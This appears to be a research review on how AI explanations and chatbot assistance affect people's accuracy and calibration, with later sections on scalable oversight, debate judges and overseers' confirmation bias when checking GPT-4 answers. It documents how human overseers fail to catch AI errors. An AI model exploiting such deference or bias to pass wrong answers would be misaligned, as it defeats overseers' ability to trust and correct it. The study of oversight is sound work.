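Current language models can argue for a diagnosis in detail, which may affect specialists differently from a heatmap or a few bullet points. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in late 2025 in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 US radiologists who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, as a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

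Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its brief answer (p = 0.040). But the model was also right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it answered briefly. That extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the brief answer, but the format had no significant effect. The published percentages imply that only eight cases remained, and these were easy, since radiologists without help got 78% of them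 right. This second check therefore had little chance of finding an effect.

Radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in about 28% with the brief answer. This comparison doesn't support the researchers' argument that step-by-step reasoning works because it helps radiologists notice when the model is wrong. Radiologists did much worse with the ranked list, following its first suggestion in 63 to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong, so the list seems to have misled them.

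Errors in the explanation also didn't make radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. In the step-by-step group, they followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the explanation was right and 94% of the time when it contained a mistake. Perhaps they already knew the answer in those cases and barely read the explanation.

After finishing, the radiologists rated how helpful the advice had been, but they did not rate their confidence case by case. The helpfulness ratings were similar for all three formats, even though accuracy differed. Reading these fixed texts is a different task from questioning a chatbot, where the user can ask for more reasons.

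### Why explanations might raise confidence

One proposed cause of the added confidence is overlap between the AI's reasons and the expert's own. When the AI highlights the same irregular border that worried a dermatologist, she in effect gets a second opinion on that feature. Chanda and colleagues could measure this overlap in their 2024 study because the clinicians had picked their own reasons in the first phase. The overlap score ran from 0 for no shared reasons to 1 for identical ones.

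The signs picked by a clinician and the AI had an average overlap of only 0.27, so a typical explanation consisted largely of signs the clinician had not picked. Two clinicians judging the same image overlapped about as much (0.28). Confidence still rose on average, so shared reasons are unlikely to be the main cause.

The correlations are consistent with this, although they involve trust in the AI's decision rather than clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. When clinician and AI gave the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.09 overall, 0.23 for melanoma, and −0.10 for nevus. The researchers attribute the negative correlation to the AI's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus, that the lesion was a "melanoma simulator", a harmless mole that resembles a melanoma. Many clinicians did not accept that reason. The relationship between overlap and confidence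 could be tested with the existing data, since the clinicians rated both confidence and trust for every image.

Another proposed cause is ease of reading. Viewers have to work out what the coloured area of a heatmap means, and they have to compare similar images carefully, but a few sentences of text give them a ready-made explanation. The public's answers in Xu's experiment, where three dermatologists had rated the quality of every explanation, fit this idea. Poor text apparently persuaded people almost as well as good text. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they still gained about 9 points more from written reasons than from similar images, and 11 points more than from heatmaps.

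Yet ease of reading doesn't explain the changes in confidence in the same experiments. Written reasons raised the public's confidence no more than a prediction alone did. Among physicians, confidence also rose with heatmaps, which are the hardest format to interpret. Written reasons may be effective at changing people's answers without making people more confident in them.

Heatmaps may raise confidence for a different reason. A heatmap shows where the AI found something but not what it found, and Chanda and colleagues describe this as a gap that the viewer fills in. A doctor who sees a suspicious feature in the highlighted area will tend to assume that the AI responded to the same feature, when it may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark on the skin. She then counts her own observation twice, once as hers and once as the AI's. No experiment covered in this report tested whether this raises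 confidence, but it would be the same kind of double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found when radiologists used AI predictions.

A third possibility is that explanations give people a feeling of understanding, which they mistake for evidence that the answer is right. Cohen and colleagues examined this in two further experiments, in which separate groups of students saw different kinds of help. In one, 100 students worked on ten hard visual puzzles. In the other, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in each experiment. The table gives the results for groups that saw a language model's written explanations.

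| | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 4.40 |
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 84% | 89% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 16% | 48% |

The students felt they understood almost equally well in both tasks, but they recovered from the AI's mistakes three times as often on the logic questions. A feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that someone can spot an error. Whether that feeling raises confidence is still unknown, because these students did not rate confidence in their own answers, and the 27 students in the three-stage experiment did not rate their understanding.

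### When an explanation exposes an error

The logic questions are the clearest case of explanations helping people catch an AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students who saw only its answer found the right one 28% of the time, compared with 48% for those who also saw its written reasoning. Overall, students who saw only the answer got 48.5% of the logic questions right. Those who also saw the reasoning got 72.5% right and were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%.

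| Help shown | Visual puzzles: accuracy | Visual puzzles: recovery from AI errors | Logic questions: accuracy | Logic questions: recovery from AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 54 to 61% | 16% | 72.5% | 48% |
| AI's probability for each option | 60.5% | 38% | 47.0% | 35% |
| Explanation written by an expert | – | – | 55.5% | 36% |

On the visual puzzles, the same kind of text had no measurable effect. All the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between formats, while students working alone scored 24.6%. Recovery from errors was lowest with written explanations and highest with probabilities, but this difference also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

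The most likely reason for the contrast is that explanations of logic questions are easier to check than explanations of visual puzzles. An explanation of a logic question refers to statements printed in front of the student, who can follow each step and notice where it fails. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes and positions in words, which the student must translate back into an image before checking it. However, the tasks used different AI models, so the experiments cannot prove that ease of checking was the cause. The model's probabilities were also less useful as a warning on the logic questions, because it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

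Medical images are more like the visual puzzles, and explanations have not clearly helped clinicians catch errors in them. In the 2024 melanoma study, agreement with wrong predictions rose by 4.8 points when clinicians saw the AI's reasons (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so a useful reduction in such errors is very unlikely. Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with and without detailed reasoning. The physicians Rosenbacke interviewed challenged only one false confirmation after seeing explanations.

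Part of the difficulty is how systems produce explanations. In Xu's experiments, one program made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the image and the diagnosis and asked it to explain the diagnosis, but not to check it. When the program misdiagnosed an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, the explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. This was plausible, and the public had no way of knowing that a harmless mole can look like that. The case is close to the first column of the opening example, where the explanation looks sound whether or not the AI is right and so should leave confidence unchanged.

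The melanoma program gave experts more to check. It looked for the signs that dermatologists use and diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two, so the signs it listed were the actual basis for the diagnosis. If it reported white lines in one corner of a lesion, a dermatologist could look at that corner, and if the lines were not there, she had a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis.

Clinicians can check explanations this way only if they know the signs. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used it did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when the AI added explanations. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues measured experience by years in dermatology rather than by use of dermoscopy, and found no such relationship. Years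 of practice may be the wrong measure of who can check the signs that the AI lists, because a dermatologist can practise for many years without often using them.

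## Confidence in work done with a chatbot

A radiologist who reads an AI's explanation usually has her own diagnosis to compare with it, but someone who works through a problem with a chatbot may have no separate answer. They paste in the question, ask about one step, object to another, and submit an answer that they and the model produced together. To say how sure they are of it, they have to judge the model's reasoning as well as their own.

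Confidence in an answer produced with a chatbot is different from confidence in one's unaided ability. A student may be rightly sure of an essay she wrote with ChatGPT and also know that she couldn't have written it alone. Her confidence in the essay affects whether she checks it before handing it in, while her confidence in her own ability affects whether she studies for an exam she must take without a chatbot and whether she feels able to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

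### Losing the signs of difficulty

People judge whether they are right partly by how hard the work felt. Someone who gets stuck, or can't decide between two options, has a reason to doubt her answer. A chatbot that replies at once in clear prose removes much of that struggle, whether or not the reply is correct. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, describe this as a way AI could weaken self-monitoring. However, only 21 of the 584 empirical papers they covered concerned AI, and most of those relied on self-reports.

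The underlying effect is older than chatbots. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites Koriat and Bjork (2005), who found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent.

Experiments from 2026 with deliberately wrong AI advice suggest more directly that people express less doubt when AI is available. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI answered "I don't know" 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With AI available, those figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised them to only 8% and 16%.

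The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, which are not built to mislead. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative, but giving fewer of them isn't irrational in itself. A person who expects a chatbot to be right nine times in ten has good reason to give its answer instead of admitting ignorance, so the mistake was failing to notice that this chatbot was less accurate than that.

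### Estimated and actual scores on a law school test

The best-known study of the problem is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), published in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026). US adults recruited online answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT. Before answering each question, they had to send at least one message to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window beside it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 ("unsure") to 100 ("certain"), and at the end estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

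In the first study, all participants used the AI. The second study added a group without it, and participants could earn a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate.

| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score (of 20) | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
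| Mean confidence when right | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The AI clearly helped. Participants in the first study averaged about 3.5 points more than the 3,543 people in an earlier study who answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.5. But they overestimated their scores by a similar amount. Nobody scored more than 16, so the average estimate was higher than the best actual score.

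The second study doesn't support the conclusion news reports drew from this, that AI inflates people's confidence, because the group without AI overestimated its score by at least as much. AI use raised the actual score by 3.6 points and the estimated score by 3.5. Confidence ratings, averaged over all answers, were about 85 with AI and 75 without, while accuracy was 67% and 49%. If the ratings are read as probabilities, people were overconfident by about 18 percentage points with AI and 27 without. This reading is rough because the slider's lower end was labelled "unsure", but there is no sign that confidence rose more than accuracy.

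The comparison has weaknesses. Fernandes and colleagues split the sample into two groups but don't say that they did so at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI and only 5 of the 250 in the other, mostly for finishing too quickly. Removing more hasty people from the group without AI may have made it look more accurate or more careful than it was.

Much of the overestimate seems to come from overrating the model. GPT-4o averaged 13.7 out of 20 on its own, but participants in the first study guessed afterwards, on average, that it would have scored 17.7. A few appear to have typed impossible numbers, but the average guess was about 18 even in the subgroups without them. Someone who accepts most of the AI's answers and thinks it gets 18 right will naturally put her own score at around 17.

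By their own accounts, 59% of participants relied heavily on the AI, often copying in the question and accepting the answer without further inquiry. About three-quarters of the 11,944 messages largely repeated the text of the question. Participants sent an average of 2.4 messages per question, but Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one, so a minority must have sent most of the messages.

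*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes another of the researchers' explanations, the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent explanation gives people a false feeling of understanding. This could contribute, but the group without AI saw no explanations and overestimated themselves just as much.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly scored no better, but they overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies). In the second study, their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well (−0.21). These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation. The questionnaire measured what people said they knew about AI, so people who generally rate themselves generously would tend to give high estimates of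 both their AI literacy and their scores.

### Is this a Dunning-Kruger effect?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people who do worst on a task tend to overestimate themselves most. In Kruger and Dunning's 1999 work, students in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average. A common claim is that chatbots make this worse by letting unskilled people produce expert-looking work.

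Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues against the usual assumption that four things move together: the quality of a person's output, her understanding, her opinion of her own ability, and her calibration. A novice's essay used to show her inexperience, so she could learn something about her ability from its quality. With a chatbot, her work can improve while her understanding stays the same.

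The main evidence is a model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to their participants' scores:

Actual share of right answers = Φ(*θ*)

Estimated share of right answers = Φ((*θ* + *b*) ÷ *σ*)

Here *θ* is the person's skill, *b* is a general tendency to overestimate, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. When *σ* is greater than 1, estimates move towards the middle of the scale, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones guess too low or only slightly too high. When *σ* is 1, this shift does not occur.

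The first study gave *b* = 0.45 and *σ* = 1.01 for people with AI, and *b* = 0.23 and *σ* = 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI. The table shows what these values imply for two people.

| Actual share right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

Without AI, the weaker person overestimates by 13 points and the stronger one underestimates by 7, the classic pattern. With AI, both overestimate, by 17 and 10 points respectively. In the second study, *σ* was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without, but the uncertainty intervals overlap, so this difference is less certain.

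The raw scores also don't fully support the claim that the effect disappeared. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Some of that gap must be an artefact, because people who scored 16 could overestimate by 4 at most, and some people fall into the lowest group through bad luck. But overestimation was not uniform across skill levels, contrary to Dolan's report.

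The scores also showed little difference in skill between participants. Everyone used the same model, which kept missing some of the same questions, and more than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16. The difference between a "high" and a "low" performer may therefore be a couple of questions on which someone happened to overrule the AI.

The model does support one argument that AI makes people overconfident. People who do well on a test usually judge their performance more accurately, so comparing people with the same score may be fairer. The first study's figures imply that someone who gets 13 out of 20 would estimate their score at 12.7 without AI and 15.9 with it. The second study's figures imply 15.4 and 16.3, a much smaller difference. The second comparison is better because both groups did the task under the same conditions, with the same bonus.

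Koch also describes a self-assessment gap that widens with AI. The gap hardly changed in the second study, which fits his more cautious statement that calibration may not improve when output does. His paper is a conceptual synthesis with no new data, and he notes that the direct evidence comes from only a few kinds of task.

### When the chatbot shows its reasoning

Newer models often display a "reasoning trace", the intermediate steps they write before giving an answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing the trace helps people judge answers they reach with an AI. The study had 559 US participants and no group that worked alone, so it compares only different kinds of AI help. Each person answered ten LSAT-style questions, and the AI was right on exactly five of them.

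One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the answer and a summary of the AI's reasoning. The third group saw the full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score (of 10) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Estimated score | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Overconfidence per answer | 19 points | 22 points | 27 points |
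| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

People who saw the full trace did worst but estimated their scores as highly as everyone else. Every group's Brier score was worse than the 0.25 a person would get by giving 50% confidence on every question. Someone in the answer-only group who gave 62% every time would have scored about 0.24, which is better than the group's actual ratings scored.

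The harm from full traces may come from the model that produced them rather than from their length. The other groups used GPT-5, but OpenAI shows only summaries of its reasoning, so the full-trace group used GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. The study used questions on which the two models were equally accurate, but GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could still have been more confusing, or more persuasive when it was wrong. The comparison between summaries and plain answers avoids this problem because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries increased trust in the AI and made the session more enjoyable, but didn't improve scores or calibration.

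The AI was also wrong on half the questions, much more often than current models usually are on such problems. The results are more relevant to hard cases, where people most need to notice an error, than to everyday use.

### Confidence in one's own ability afterwards

Fernandes and colleagues asked participants in the first study how many of the 20 questions they could solve without AI, both before and after about an hour with ChatGPT. The average answer was 11.6 both times. If people took credit for the AI's work, their estimates of their own ability should have risen. Participants probably did overestimate themselves, since the earlier sample without AI averaged 9.5, but they did so by the same amount before using ChatGPT.

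These participants never took the test alone, so a hypothetical question can't show whether any individual was right about this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) included a test without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 704 UK adults to practise ten fraction problems with or without a chatbot, which gave complete answers only on request. Some of those with the chatbot also saw feedback on how they were using it, earned fewer points for asking for more help, or both. Everyone then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without AI, attempted them, and rated their confidence in each answer.

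| | No AI | AI only | AI with feedback | AI with reward | AI with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on unaided test | 65% | 62% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| Underestimate (of 6 problems) | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

People in every group underestimated themselves on average. Neither the size of the underestimate (p = 0.219) nor the AUROC (p = 0.662) differed significantly between groups. The AUROC figures exclude 303 people who got all six problems right or all six wrong, because the measure needs at least one right answer and one wrong answer.

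A test across five groups can miss a difference between people who had the chatbot and people who didn't. The four AI groups together underestimated their performance by an average of 0.59 problems, compared with 0.93 for the group without AI. The p-value for this difference, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 0.03. The researchers did not plan this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that practising with AI made people slightly more confident relative to their performance, which reduced their underconfidence.

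The experiment also made it hard for participants to develop a false sense of mastery. They saw the correct solution after each practice problem, and fewer than 40% of those in the AI-only group ever asked the chatbot for a complete answer. Students who get answers more freely may be less aware of what they have failed to learn. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024) with 994 students, in which access to a standard GPT-4 chatbot raised maths performance during practice by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. Maier and colleagues note that the students did not recognise the decline. A version of the chatbot with safeguards for learning largely avoided the decline in exam scores.

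In the fraction experiment, people who felt more confident about the task beforehand asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test. Confidence in one's own ability may therefore affect how much work a person hands over, as well as being affected by it. But people who were already good at fractions needed less help, so confidence itself may not have made the difference.

### Programmers, executives and other professionals

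Most of the participants so far were members of the public solving puzzles, but a study of programming offers some evidence on people working in their own field. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, many of them students, security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

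Here, confidence rose while security fell, which is worse than the pattern on the LSAT, where confidence and accuracy rose together. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023), a later experiment, found a much smaller problem with the code itself. Among 58 student programmers, those with an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so they are poor guides to how secure AI-assisted code is today. They are better evidence that programmers can miss faults in their own working code, because they see immediately that it runs but usually see no sign of a security hole.

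Programmers have also misjudged how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well and could use AI on a random selection of them. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, a gap of 39 percentage points. The slowdown itself reflects the tools of early 2025.

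People make the same mistake on trivial tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on tasks such as simple arithmetic and short summaries. People predicted that AI would save an average of 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which could be due to chance. On the easiest tasks, it made them about 10 seconds slower. Experience didn't correct the error. People assigned to use AI on two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone, and were more inclined to think it was faster. These beliefs concern speed rather than correctness, but they show that people can badly misjudge AI's contribution even when it is easy to measure.

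Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Each made a forecast alone, then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the question with peers, and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were worse than those of the executives who talked to peers. Discussion with peers made people more cautious, whereas in Heath and Gonzalez's studies interaction raised confidence.

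The executives' confidence is hard to interpret because the researchers inferred it partly from precision, treating a forecast to a decimal place as a sign of overconfidence. Some executives may have copied a precise figure from ChatGPT. Everyone who made a forecast on the same day also faced the same outcome, so 300 forecasts provide far less evidence about accuracy than answers to 300 separate questions would. If the shares had happened to rise sharply, the more optimistic group would have seemed to have better judgment.

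A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University covers many more kinds of work. As Koch reports, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI's ability more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more active checking and steering. Self-confidence may therefore protect people against carelessly accepting what the AI produces. However, both the confidence and the critical thinking were self-reported, and people who think highly of their own ability may also think highly of their own checking.

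Randomised trials in law and forecasting have concentrated on the quality of the work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) had law students complete realistic legal tasks with and without AI, and mainly measured quality and speed. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) had 991 people answer forecasting questions with help from language models. Two advanced assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28% compared with a weaker chatbot, even though the researchers had instructed one to be overconfident. With little extra effort, the researchers in both trials could have measured participants' calibration by asking how likely each memo or forecast was to be good enough and comparing the answers with the grades and outcomes.

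| Study | Experts in the task? | Belief compared with outcomes? | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, secure code | Mixed, many students | Yes, belief that the code was secure | Yes |
| Becker and colleagues, software tasks | Yes | Yes, but for time saved | Yes, by task |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues, share price | Executives, not specialist forecasters | Partly, with precision as a sign of confidence | Yes |
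| Lee and colleagues, survey | Knowledge workers in their own jobs | No | No |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, legal tasks | Law students | Not a main outcome | Yes |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, forecasts | No | Not a main outcome | Yes |

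## How confident people are when they check an AI's answers

People who check AI outputs, called overseers, may have to judge whether a factual answer is correct, a chatbot has deceived a user, or an AI agent has planned something unsafe. As outputs become longer and harder to judge, researchers are testing whether AI can help overseers check them, an approach called scalable or amplified oversight.

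Rechecking the answers an overseer is least confident in catches her mistakes only if she doubts the answers she gets wrong. But she often sees the AI's answer before forming her own view, as annotators do when they are shown suggested labels. She may also be unable to answer the question alone, so she has little to compare the AI's answer with.

Most participants in these experiments were not credentialed experts in the subjects they judged. Researchers usually recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies, or Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

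### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 192 people from Prolific each got four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, typically for about seven minutes per question, and then gave new probabilities. They couldn't look anything up elsewhere, and they were told that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

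The researchers had put the same questions to the AI beforehand. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, or 75%.

| | Before questioning the AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the AI's answer | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Probability given to the correct answer | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Share of answers right | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Participants became much more accurate, but they still did worse than they would have by accepting the AI's original answer every time (p = 0.007).

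The average probability of 0.81 is higher than the AI's 75% accuracy, but this doesn't prove that people overrated the AI, because the researchers averaged the probabilities on the log-odds scale, which usually gives a more extreme result than a plain average. Comparing the questions the AI got right with those it got wrong is more informative. When the AI was right, people multiplied their odds on its answer by about 4.5, enough to take someone from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, they multiplied them by about 2.2, enough to take the same person to 69%. The conversation therefore raised people's confidence more when the AI was right, but on average it also made them surer of wrong answers.

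Each participant had one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) ended up answering it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations to find out why. In 20, the AI happened to support the correct answer during the chat. In 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies, so careful questioning caught about one in five of the 192 errors. The other 12 included people who clicked the wrong option by accident or learned nothing useful. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that makes the same mistake consistently.

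An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who questioned a model did better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Perhaps they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. That strategy needs only a rough sense of one's own knowledge, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The message counts are weak evidence for it, though, since hard questions take longer to discuss anyway.

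### Why deferring can improve the Brier score

Half of the participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment read an argument by the AI for each of the two answers before questioning it. Those who did multiplied their odds on the AI's original answer by 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for those who didn't. An AI that is right 75% of the time justifies a factor of 3 for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

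Reading both arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. In an unplanned analysis, reading them made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001). But people who read the arguments had worse Brier scores than those who did not (0.376 versus 0.329, where lower is better; p = 0.006).

These scores seem to add the errors on both possible answers, which doubles the usual figure. If they didn't, a score of 0.376 would mean that people who were right 73% of the time were certain of every wrong answer and only about 62% sure of the right ones. Halving the scores gives about 0.165 without the arguments and 0.188 with them.

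The researchers' explanation is that people who hadn't read the arguments deferred more to the AI, which helps when the AI is usually right. The table shows the usual Brier score for two hypothetical people who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. One always gives the AI's answer an 80% chance of being right, and the other always gives it 60%.

| AI's accuracy | Always 80% | Always 60% |
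|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The person who defers more to the AI scores better when the AI is good and worse when it is poor, although she is no better at spotting errors in either case.

Deference can't be the whole explanation. If an AI is right 75% of the time, someone with no idea which answers are wrong can score no better than 0.1875, by giving every answer a 75% probability. People who had not read the arguments beat that score, so they must have had some idea which answers were right. People who had read both arguments only matched it. They caught more errors, and their accuracy on the questions the AI got right did not noticeably fall, so their worse score probably came from giving too little probability to many correct answers.

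Researchers who chose between these two methods by Brier score would reject the one that caught more of the AI's mistakes. If oversight is meant to catch mistakes, researchers need to report accuracy and confidence separately for the cases where the AI is wrong.

### Judges in debates

Reading both arguments is a short version of debate, an oversight method in which two debaters defend opposite answers and a human judge picks one. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the best-known experiments, the adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always deferred to the adviser would do no better than chance.

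In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a story while seeing only the short passages that debaters or advisers quoted. The judges were best calibrated when humans debated, with an expected calibration error of 0.11. In these debates, they tended to be underconfident when they gave a probability below 90%, while judges with a single human adviser tended to be overconfident. But in every version of the experiment, judges were overconfident when they gave 90% or more. This is a serious problem for oversight because a project would be most likely to accept those answers without a second check.

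*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which language models debated before 21 human judges, who were selected partly for the quality of their explanations. The judges were slightly more confident in debates than in consultancies. Their calibration also varied less between judges in debates, mainly because judges in consultancies differed greatly in how they coped with an adviser that defended a wrong answer.

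*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured judges' confidence before and after the arguments. Their Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with a single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges' score after debate and much better than their score after a single adviser. The 0.335 is close to the score in the table for someone who puts 80% on the answer of an adviser who is wrong half the time.

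These experiments show that debate can protect judges from an adviser who is often wrong, but not that it would help someone overseeing an AI that picks the answer it rates most likely and is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten simply consulting a modern frontier model of that kind.

### Twenty minutes of research

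In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, at $17.50 per question, to answer 48 questions each on the same subjects over several weeks. The freelancers gave one probability before seeing the AI's answer, another after reading the answer and its reasoning, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. The AI was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and it was again right 75% of the time.

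After doing their research, the freelancers were no more accurate than the AI. They got 74% of the questions right, or 73% if they also saw AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers got 73%. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

After doing their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers than they had been just after reading them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers show the size of this rise in a graph but do not give a number. Their published results allow an estimate of the total change in confidence from before the freelancers saw the AI's answer to the end of their research.

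Let *x* be the average rise in the log odds they gave to the AI's answer when it was right, and *y* the rise when it was wrong. For freelancers who didn't see the suggestions, the log odds of the correct answer rose by 1.17 on average, and the shift towards the AI's answer was 0.72 larger when it was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so:

0.75*x* − 0.25*y* = 1.17

*x* − *y* = 0.72

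This gives *x* = 1.98 and *y* = 1.26.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on the AI's answer multiplied by | about 7 | about 3.5 |
| Someone who starts at 50% ends at | 88% | 78% |

The estimated rise in confidence covers both reading the AI's answer and researching it. If reading the AI's wrong answers also made people more confident in them, the rise during research alone must have been smaller than the estimate.

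The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who knew only that and did no research should have been 75% confident in each of its answers. After 20 minutes of research, a typical freelancer was slightly more than 75% confident in the wrong ones. The research raised confidence more when the AI was right, but it did not make people doubt the wrong answers enough to catch them.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. This would be an easy mistake to make, because an answer can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion. The last 39 freelancers showed the same pattern even though they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

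Another possible explanation is that some questions were misleading. If the information people found online pointed to the wrong answer, they might have become surer of it without seeing the AI's version. The ten people who worked without the AI were wrong on 27% of the questions, so research on these subjects often failed anyway. Comparing how sure people with and without the AI became of the same wrong answers would help separate the two explanations, although ten people are too few to settle the question.

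The AI's suggestions for what to look up made the freelancers less sure of right answers and no less sure of wrong ones. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help, so better suggestions might have helped.

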